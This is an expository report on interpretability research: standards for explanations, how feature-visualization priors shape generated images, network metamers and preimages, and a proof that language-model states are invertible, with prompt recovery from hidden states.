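Another lenient view allows an explanation to contain deliberate falsehoods. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to critics who say that many methods for explaining AI provide only "ersatz understanding", because the explanation works differently from the system and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher's main case is LIME, a program that explains single decisions. For a photograph, LIME covers regions in grey, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The classifier doesn't calculate that sum, but LIME still revealed that one classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

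Scientists use false models too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. One model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher argues that such falsehoods, called idealizations, can improve understanding, and identifies some signs that distinguish them from mistakes. An idealization makes the model simple enough to use. It may mark something as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero interaction between molecules, or it may leave out some real causes so that another pattern is easier to see, as the assumptions about bats do. Fleisher also expects a model to fit the data and predict well, because a falsehood can be simple without being useful.

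According to Fleisher, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information. The explanation doesn't have to describe every step, and there may be other ways to gain understanding.

Fleisher doesn't discuss generated images, and the argument only partly applies to them. The dog's head is simple, but the image doesn't show why something was left out. When LIME greys out part of a photograph, it has estimated that this part made little difference. The generated image has no tail, which could mean that tails make no difference, that they lower the activation, or that the search stopped at a local peak before adding one. Researchers also can't measure the image's accuracy, because it makes no predictions. They can count the mistakes of LIME's weighted sum, which predicts what the classifier will do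 with new variations of the photograph.

The defence does apply to claims that a researcher derives from the image. The claim "The activation rises with the visibility of the snout and eyes" could be a good idealization even if fifty other properties have small effects, but it would need the same support as any other scientific model. Fleisher concedes that existing methods often lack this support, because they can disagree about which properties mattered most and some are easy to fool. The argument shows that such explanations are possible in principle, but not how many current ones succeed.

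### How philosophers of interpretability apply these standards

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets one of the strictest standards. It requires an explanation to have four properties:

- Model-level means that the explanation concerns the neural network itself and not the larger system around it, such as a program that writes prompts or chooses words from the network's output.
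- Ontic means that it refers to things that really exist in the model, and not to convenient fictions that help people think about it.
- Causal-mechanistic means that it follows the causes step by step from beginning to end, without unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable means that it has testable consequences, which could turn out to be wrong.

The image of a dog's head gives information about the network, so it meets the model-level requirement reasonably well, except for anything the generating method added. The channel and its activation are real, but "dog's head" describes something in the model only if the model has parts that respond to dogs' heads as such. The image contains no chain of causes. It also can't be falsified, although the statement "this channel responds more strongly to dogs' heads than to mops" can be.

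The same paper defines explanatory faithfulness, which is easy to confuse with reproducing an internal state. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the model's over a range of inputs. When a generated input reproduces the state that a photograph caused, the activations also match, but this doesn't test an explanation because the network calculated both sets. To test one, a researcher would have to write down the proposed steps, calculate the activations from those steps alone, and compare them with the network's.

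The paper also adapts the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for whether activations represent something. The dog's-head channel would pass if its activations carried information about dogs' heads across many inputs, if removing this information made the network worse at its task, and if copying it into the network's processing of a cat photograph made the network more likely to mistake the cat for a dog. A single generated image cannot establish any of these conditions.

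Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers have met a mechanistic standard. Their main example is a study of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers began with feature visualization and used the images to sort neurons into families. They then traced the connections back to the input and checked the neurons' responses to natural photographs. To check whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, they also tested them with artificial curves, and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the proposed explanation, and it responded much as the original did.

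Kästner and Crook warn that relying too heavily on visualizations invites confirmation bias, because researchers make many choices in producing them. If the study had stopped at the images, it would have produced a plausible label for each neuron but no account of how the neurons worked together. The obvious objection to requiring a full investigation every time is that this one took a lot of resources. Kästner and Crook accept that such an investigation may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

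In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has a single correct division into parts. Some programs that search a network for meaningful directions find more or fewer depending on their settings. One setting might produce a single direction for dogs, while another might produce a separate direction for each breed. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues suggest that both divisions may be useful, and that researchers should judge them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

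This conflicts with the view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that each model has one ideal explanation. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds because, according to the same paper, the best explanation for a person depends on what they already know, what they want to do and how much precision they need.

Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature". It can mean a part of the model, such as a channel, which they call the vehicle, or a property of the input, such as being a dog's head, which they call the vehicle's content. A generated image is at most evidence about content. The researcher chose the channel before the search began, so the search can't show that this channel was the right part of the network to study. Even the content remains uncertain, because a picture of a dog's head looks the same whether the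 channel represents dogs' heads or anything shaped like one, including a toy.

### Matching the standard to the purpose

Someone exploring an unfamiliar network for ideas can reasonably accept a good example. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a forbidden property needs reliable answers to what-if questions but may not need to know every step of the mechanism. The case for a mechanistic standard is strongest when people have to anticipate failures that ordinary testing would miss. Kästner and Crook cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Identifying the label as influential didn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could explain and predict the mistake once they found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names.

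The table gives what the dog's head, or any other generated input, delivers under each standard before anyone does further work.

| Standard | What a generated input alone delivers | What is still missing | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | An input that produces the activation, and ideas about which parts to look for | The parts, their connections and their effect on later layers | No |
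| Interventionist | The effects of tiny pixel changes near the images in the search | The separate effects of properties such as the snout, and the effect of changing the unit | Only for those pixel changes |
| Prediction-based | Material for a hypothesis | A stated prediction that succeeds on new inputs | No |
| Exemplification, as Mann applies it | An image with fewer irrelevant details than a photograph | Evidence that the visible properties matter in ordinary inputs | Possibly, if viewers read it correctly |
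| Idealization, as Fleisher defends it | A simple picture of one strong response | A claim whose accuracy someone can measure | Not until someone derives such a claim |
| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable | Information about a real unit in the network | A causal chain without gaps, and a claim that could prove false | No |

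## Generating the input and recording what the method adds

The dog's head in the picture tells us about the network only if the network, not the generating method, caused it to appear. Every method involves choices that affect the picture, such as where the search starts and how strongly it penalizes rough textures. Researchers need to record these choices and test how much of the picture depends on them.

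### Searching without a prior

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced activation maximization in 2009, with almost no constraints to keep the images natural. On ordinary image classifiers, searching for images this way usually produces noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ran this search on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier, and labelled the result a "rubbish example".

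A search that returns an image resembling noise can still have succeeded, because the image does produce a high activation. Photographs consist mostly of broad, gradual changes in brightness, but networks also respond to fine patterns that rarely occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated pixel changes. The claim that the input produces the state is as true of this noise as of any attractive picture, but a person can't read any content in the noise.

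The generated input also depends on whether the method maximizes a category's score or its probability. A classifier calculates a score for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only categories are "dog" and "cat", and an image scores 2 for each, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the cat score to −2 raises the probability of "dog" to 98% without making the image any more like a dog. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* therefore maximizes the score.

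The starting image helps determine which local peak the search reaches. To find several peaks, *Feature Visualization* generates a group of images together and penalizes them for resembling each other. For one channel of the classifier GoogLeNet, a single search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some images in the group had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. In the dataset, the channel also responded to a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. However, the penalty can itself make unrelated details such as eyes appear.

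### Penalties for roughness and random shifts

By 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi had added a penalty called total variation to the matching formula. It raises each difference between neighbouring pixels to a chosen power and adds up the results. Suppose a row of four pixels goes from black to white either suddenly (0, 0, 1, 1) or gradually (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). Both rows have a penalty of 1 with a power of 1, but with a power of 2 the gradual row's penalty falls to ⅓ while the sudden row's stays at 1. With a power of 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their images. A power of 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Soft edges in such a picture may therefore come from the penalty rather than the network.

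They also measured how the penalty's strength affected the match. The error below is the distance between the generated image's state and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the states of two different photographs.

| Strength of the penalty | Error at the first layer | Error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 8.5% |

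Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weakest penalty for the early layers and the strongest for the late ones. At the last layer, a much weaker penalty gave very accurate matches, but the images barely resembled natural ones, so they accepted a worse match to get a picture that people could interpret. They could have set the strength with an automatic procedure that minimizes the error, but they judged by eye because they wanted meaningful images. The accuracy of the match therefore can't justify the more readable picture.

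*Feature Visualization* combined two other techniques in 2017. The first describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The second shifts, resizes and rotates the image slightly at random before each step. If z lists the waves, F⁻¹ adds them up into an image and τ is the random change, then each step is

z ← z + η · ∂f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))/∂z

The random changes suppress much of the noise, because a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working when the image shifts. They also favour patterns that a unit responds to in many positions, even if the unit is sensitive to exact position in ordinary use. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. *Feature Visualization* could not determine whether using waves only speeds up the search or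 also leads it to different peaks.

### Trained image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger prior, a second network that draws images. They took a generator G that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had already trained to turn CaffeNet's internal states back into photographs. G draws an image from a list of numbers y, and the search adjusts y instead of the image to maximize

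f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where the second term discourages extreme values of y. The search can now reach only images that the generator can draw, and many of the results look almost like photographs.

A learned generator makes it harder to tell where each detail comes from. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a generated image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass whenever it draws a mower. *Feature Visualization* warns that strong priors can bring back the misleading correlations that generating images was meant to avoid. Trained inverters for language models have the same problem, since they learn from ordinary text.

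The generator also affects comparisons between networks. Its pictures were clearest for CaffeNet, whose states it had learned to invert, and tended to get worse for networks whose designs were less like CaffeNet's. A blurry picture could therefore mean that the generator is a poor fit for the network. Nguyen and colleagues also tried many random settings for the search and kept those that gave the best images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was.

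### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs, usually 50, rather than for the highest possible activation. For an output unit, the references are random photographs from the category the unit represents. For a unit inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.

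The program compares distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the generated image and 0, 2 and 9 in the reference. The program pairs the two sets in order from lowest to highest, so the targets for the three positions are 9, 0 and 2. The penalty is the average squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. An image that repeats the same eye thirty times would have too many high activations, so this penalty discourages the repetition common in earlier methods.

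Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP could recognize the categories in pictures made for ResNet50, a standard classifier. CLIP classified 66.6% of *VITAL*'s pictures correctly, close to its 69.1% for real photographs. It classified 12.9% correctly for MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph. *VITAL*'s pictures are therefore easier to recognize, but this is weak evidence about ResNet50 because the reference photographs already belonged to the right category.

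Reference photographs also contain things that don't matter to the unit. For units inside the network, *VITAL* therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Görgün and colleagues tried the same weighting on the output unit for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. They concluded that the classifier relies on the cap and the colour of the spore print, and apparently not on the stem that people expect in a picture of a mushroom. They acknowledge a trade-off, since the complete mushroom is easier for people to understand.

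### Treating the answer as a distribution

All these methods normally offer one picture, or a few, as the answer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead ask how a unit's activation should change the probabilities of natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation it causes. They look for a new distribution q whose average activation reaches a chosen level and which otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The solution is

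q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where a higher β gives the activation more influence. To see how this works, suppose there are only three kinds of image (the figures are invented).

| Image | Activation | Probability when β = 0 | Probability when β = 1 | Probability when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lawn | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Dog from the side | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Dog's face | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |

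A search for the maximum would return only the face. The distribution also shows that the unit responds weakly to dogs from the side.

Zhou and colleagues use this framework to show that every penalty is an implicit prior. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the most probable x under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior, so a researcher who penalizes roughness assumes that smooth images are more probable.

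They also argue that the single most probable image can be unlike nearly all the images that activate the unit. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture, and steer each step towards higher activation. They tested the method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, each a direction in the model's activations. Activation levels were similar for every method compared. Four people who did not know which method had made the pictures rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

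These ratings measure how clear a concept is, not whether it belongs to DINOv3, and a better image generator alone could raise them. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior over natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses. Their formula has the advantage of keeping the prior separate. When β is zero, the generator produces what it would have produced anyway, so a researcher can increase β and see what changes.

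### Measuring the prior's share

The main difficulty is that people can't interpret a picture generated without a prior, but a strong prior may add the features they interpret. Controlled comparisons can help separate what the prior adds from what comes from the model's internal state.

One test keeps the prior fixed and changes the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of CaffeNet on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters rearranged in one version, their colours swapped in another and their details blurred in the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered categories, and mostly normal images for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the generator does not impose natural layout, colour and sharpness on every picture, but it doesn't settle whether a particular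 detail, such as the grass under the mower, comes from the unit.

The opposite approach is to keep the network and change the prior. The supplement to *VITAL* reports a test that added 20 photographs from other categories to each category's references. CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50, the network under study, still put 99.9% of them in the intended category. Its answers didn't reflect the change in what the pictures appeared to show, so we can't use a high score from that network to decide which picture is the better guide to content.

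The most direct version of this test is to remove the prior. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) reports that a plain search over pixels is enough to produce meaningful pictures for some networks whose training included deliberately misleading images. Much more of what those pictures show can then be attributed to the network, but the result doesn't hold for networks with ordinary training.

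Another control is to run the procedure on an untrained network. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) did this with VGG, an image classifier. They reconstructed photographs from the states of a trained copy and of copies with random weights, with no penalty for unnatural images. The random copies gave better reconstructions. At the fifth pooling layer, the trained copy rarely yielded even the outlines of objects, while the random one still gave recognizable pictures. For their main random network, He and colleagues had picked the best of several sets of random weights at each layer, but copies without this selection also gave closer reconstructions than the trained one.

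A clear reconstruction is therefore no evidence that training taught the network anything about the objects in the picture. The details missing from a reconstruction may be more informative. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) suggests that trained networks reconstruct images less well than untrained networks do because they discard information that classification doesn't need.

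*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the results of any interpretability method with those from randomized networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. These comparisons can support a finding as well as undermine it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that simple properties such as colour best predicted the units of an untrained network, while category labels better predicted those of the trained one. In language models, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features without generating inputs. With random weights, its score for Qwen 3.5-4B fell from 0.801 to 0.608, where 0.5 is chance, and none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75.

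### A worked case: pictures for a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a network that predicts brain activity. TRIBE v2 takes activations from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and predicts the response of a person's brain at about 20,000 points on its surface. Bladon and Bent chose seven visual regions and searched for a still image that minimizes

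−(mean predicted activation in the region) + w · (mean predicted activation elsewhere) + λ‖S‖²

where S lists the waves that make up the image. The middle term is there because images that drive one region tend to drive its neighbours too. It did not always succeed. The image for the region V3 produced a predicted activation of 0.179 there but 0.251 in V4.

Bladon and Bent ran five restarts for each region, which gave 35 pictures. From V1 to V4 the patterns became larger and more organized, as neuroscientists would expect. The pictures for MT, a region that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast. Those for the fusiform face area (FFA) contained eyes, noses and mouths. The pictures for a region that responds to places showed only straight lines, and they declined to interpret them as scenes.

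They describe the method as free of priors because it doesn't use an image generator, which could have supplied the faces. The method still has several priors in the broader sense used in this report.

| Choice | Setting | Possible effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Five random seeds per region | Different arrangements of similar features |
| Image size | 64 × 64 grid of waves, enlarged to 256 × 256 | No very fine texture |
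| Colour | Grey only | No coloured texture |
| Penalties | w = 1, λ = 0.001 | Patterns more specific to the region, with less fine texture |
| Time | One still frame repeated 64 times | No real movement |
| Choice for display | All restarts, with one FFA picture replaced by hand | A clearer face |

Some of these choices made a measurable difference. In an early test, starting with a coarse image and adding detail later raised the ratio of activation in the FFA to average activation in the other regions from 3.59 to 13.33. Allowing colour barely raised the FFA's activation, from 0.339 to 0.343, but it covered the face with a pink and teal tint and fine texture. Bladon and Bent preferred the grey version as a more faithful measure of the response to a face, a judgement they could not have made from the activations alone.

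The best evidence that the faces come from the network is that every region had the same settings. If the priors alone produced faces, they should have appeared for the other regions too. The five restarts are weaker evidence because they share the same priors, but they show the faces don't depend on a particular starting image. Bladon and Bent compared activations with those for random noise, which gave −0.020 in the FFA. Repeating the searches on a copy with random weights would instead test whether the streaks and lines depend on training.

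Even if the face in the generated image comes from the network, it is an extreme case. The one photograph of a face tested gave an activation of 0.080, about a quarter of what the generated image gave. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that a network processes generated images like this one the way it processes natural ones.

The restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent used the highest activation in each region for their main numbers, but in their figure of all 35 pictures they replaced one FFA result with the clearest face the method had ever produced. They disclosed the replacement and recommend choosing representative pictures by inspecting several restarts. Choosing pictures this way makes a figure easier to read, but it also favours the picture that best fits what the researcher expected to find. A fairer test would show all the original restarts,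 without labels, to people who don't know which region each picture was meant to activate.

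## Finding the other inputs that give the same state

Restarting a search produces a handful of inputs with the same internal state, but there may be infinitely many others. The set of all inputs that give the same state is called the preimage of that state. A researcher can compare the inputs in the preimage to work out what the state records about an input and what it leaves out. For a very small layer, we can find the whole preimage by hand.

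### A layer small enough to solve

Suppose a layer takes in three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs two activations:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − 1)

ReLU is a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input (2, 1, 0) gives the state (3, 0), because 2 + 1 is 3 and 0 − 1 is negative.

A search for other inputs with this state might return (0, 3, 0.5). Here x₂ and h₁ are both 3, so someone who saw only this input could reasonably guess that h₁ copies x₂. The original input rules out that guess, because x₂ was 1 there, but many other wrong rules fit both inputs, such as h₁ = x₁²/2 + x₂. Ruling this one out requires another input with the same state, such as (5, −2, 1).

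The full preimage is easy to derive. The first activation equals 3 only when x₁ + x₂ = 3, and the second equals 0 whenever x₃ is 1 or less. The preimage of (3, 0) is therefore every input with

x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₃ ≤ 1

Finding the other inputs reveals a rule that a single match does not. The state records the sum of the first two numbers but not the numbers themselves. It also records that x₃ is at most 1, but not its exact value.

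The preimage of one state shows only which inputs produce that state. A layer with h₁ = ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂) − 3) would also output 3 exactly when the sum is 3, but it would output 7 when the sum is 5. A researcher can tell the two layers apart by finding the preimages of several states.

Even a complete set of preimages doesn't show how the layer calculates the sum or whether later layers use it. The layer might add the two numbers directly, or average them and double the result.

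The preimage also depends on which inputs we allow. If x₂ is always 1 in ordinary use, then x₁ must be 2 whenever h₁ is 3, and the layer never receives the matching input (5, −2, 1).

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* gives a formula for the number of independent directions in which an input can change slightly without changing the state:

d − r

Here d is how many numbers the input contains, and r is the number of independent directions in which a small change alters the state. This r is the rank of the Jacobian, the layer's table of derivatives. At the input (2, 1, 0), d is 3 and r is 1, because h₂ stays at zero when x₃ changes slightly. The other two directions are free. One is raising x₁ while lowering x₂, or the reverse, and the other is changing x₃. If x₃ were above 1, changing it would change h₂, and only the first direction would be free.

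If a colour image has 150,528 numbers and a layer has 1,000 activations, r can't exceed 1,000, so at least 149,528 directions are free. We should therefore expect an image network to have many metamers, but we can't tell from the formula what they look like.

### Metamers that people cannot recognize

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, generated metamers by adjusting noise until a network responded to it as it did to a natural image or sound. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognize such metamers. They used no prior because a prior can make an image look natural and so hide a difference between the network and people.

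They accepted a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of two randomly chosen natural examples match each other.

Participants only had to identify what a metamer showed, not say whether it looked identical to its original, as people do in colour matching. Feather and colleagues chose this easier test because a network trained on a single task may discard details that people notice but don't need for that task.

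Two vision experiments tested ten standard networks, with 22 and 21 participants who sorted images into 16 categories. In the hearing experiment, 20 participants listened to two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from 793 options. In both vision and hearing, people recognized the metamers less often the later the matched layer was. At the latest layers of the vision networks, human recognition was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognized these metamers as well as they recognized natural images.

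Feather and colleagues then tested several possible explanations:

- Poor matches were not the cause. The correlations were generally close to 1, and the small differences between them didn't predict which metamers people could recognize.
- Training with category labels was not the cause either, since four networks that had learned without labels gave similar results.
- Two networks trained to rely less on texture had metamers that were just as hard to recognize.
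- Adding a penalty for roughness to the search made the metamers of one network easier to recognize, but nowhere near as easy as natural images.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it, helped more. People recognized the metamers of these networks significantly more often, though still not reliably at late layers. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this effect.

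Other networks also failed to recognize most late-layer metamers of a standard network. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, people tended to recognize the metamers that other networks recognized. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

These results count against a simple form of the content claim, which says that when a photograph of a dog gives a late-layer state, the state represents the visible dog. If an image that looks like noise gives nearly the same state, the state doesn't require a visible dog. The two images share some pattern that affects the network's state but that people can't pick out.

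Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people recognizing a network's metamers doesn't prove much about the network. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass this test perfectly, because each image's only metamer would be the image itself. They also note that their search may not sample all metamers evenly. Uneven sampling couldn't explain why people fail to recognize the metamers the search found, but it might make one network look worse than another.

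### Other networks and larger changes

The same method works on networks that process graphs, which are sets of items with links between them, such as Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* kept the links fixed and searched for new descriptions of the papers that gave the same activations in the first layer. For a standard network called GCN, the new descriptions were only 11.4% similar to the originals, yet the network gave 96.4% of the papers the same label. If the activations had matched perfectly, every label would have stayed the same, because nothing else that the later layers use had changed.

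A search over the links instead of the descriptions failed. Even when the new links were almost identical to the old ones, only about 80% of the labels stayed the same. The networks were therefore insensitive to large changes in the descriptions but sensitive to small changes in the links. Wider layers and adversarial training both reduced the insensitivity. The paper calls this insensitivity a mismatch with human intuition, but it measured similarity with a formula rather than asking people to judge the graphs.

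Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer while changing the activation of a single later unit as little as possible. A search that starts from noise and stops at a match doesn't maximize the difference from the original. Tausani and colleagues applied Stretch-and-Squeeze to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, such as the unit for "cup".

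When the search maximized the difference in pixels, the images ended up an average distance of 271 from the reference. An all-black and an all-white image of that size are about 388 apart, so this is a very large change. What changed depended on the layer at which the search measured the difference:

| Where the search maximized the difference | What mainly changed |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness and contrast |
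| A middle layer | Texture and colour |
| A late layer | Viewpoint, or the number of objects |

A single search would have produced only one of these rows, and a researcher might have concluded that the "cup" unit is unaffected by lighting but missed that it also tolerates changes of viewpoint.

Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. As the search moved from pixels to later layers, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognize, while the standard network's became easier. People recognized the images that maximize each unit about as well as natural photographs, so comparing only those images would have made adversarial training look more successful than it was.

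These results have two limitations. In the pixel search, the unit's activation fell by 34% on average, so the images are not strict metamers. The method also produces its images with a trained generator, which makes them look fairly natural and excludes the noise that Feather and colleagues found.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) asked how far metamers carry over between network designs in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They used the activations of each of 80 image networks, from 15 families, to predict eight people's brain responses in two visual areas, which gave 1,280 models. They then generated 9,000 images. For each image, every model in one family had to make predictions close to those it made for an original photograph.

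The error scale runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for the average difference between two unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 when the images were tested on models from the same family and 0.413 on models from other families. All these models had learned to predict the same brain data from photographs, yet they differed in which changes to an image left their predictions the same. Models that predict well on ordinary images can therefore have different preimages.

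Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarially trained networks at least categorize images much as people do, as Feather and colleagues' results might suggest. Instead of metamers, they used 1,008 images, made with an image generator, on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labelled an image "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

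The four classifiers used to make the images predicted people's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The classifiers' low accuracy is partly a result of the design. Exactly one of the two classifiers used for each image could agree with a given person, so their average accuracy had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have usually agreed with people, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

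### Why an exact match returns the original text

Language models give a very different result. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each position. It uses the list at the last position to predict the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different states at this position, so the exact preimage of such a state almost surely contains only the original prompt.

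The proof covers transformers that read text from left to right, the design behind most current language models. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose any two different prompts, and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the model has weights θ. The states are identical only if D(θ) = 0.
2. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, an especially strong kind of smoothness, so D is real-analytic too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a thin curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
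3. D is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, we can choose weights that switch off everything except the numbers representing the last token and its position. If the difference comes earlier, we can make one part of the model copy information from that position to the last one.
4. Training starts from random weights. The probability that they fall on a set without volume is zero, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point would almost surely miss the curve.
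5. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't squash the region flat, except at weights that themselves form a set without volume. The probability therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

This is consistent with the worked layer, where infinitely many inputs gave one state, because a search over an image can adjust brightness by any amount, while a prompt has to consist of whole tokens. Suppose a layer outputs x₁ + √2·x₂. Infinitely many pairs of real numbers give the same output, but no two pairs of whole numbers do, because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers.

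The proof assumes that the model uses smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero. It also assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training with finitely many gradient steps of sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could deliberately build a counterexample by giving two tokens the same embedding.

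The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are, and rounding on a computer could erase a tiny difference. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and counted two states as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no such pair at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last.

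They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the resulting states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to as few as four bits didn't produce any collisions either, although the proof doesn't cover rounded weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues then used the result to recover prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the states at every position of a chosen layer, not just the last. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can work from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SIPIT tries a, b and c in the first position and keeps a, the only one that gives the right state. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and keeps "a b".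 A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V attempts, and usually far fewer because SIPIT uses derivatives to choose which tokens to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published SIPIT code on another 100 prompts and recovered all of them exactly. Their own method searches over lists of numbers that don't have to match any real token, then converts the result to a real token. On ten-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 35.0% with its fastest settings and 97.5% when it searched for longer and checked many more tokens at the end. Its failures were easy to spot because the accumulated matching error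 was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong prompt than for a correct one.

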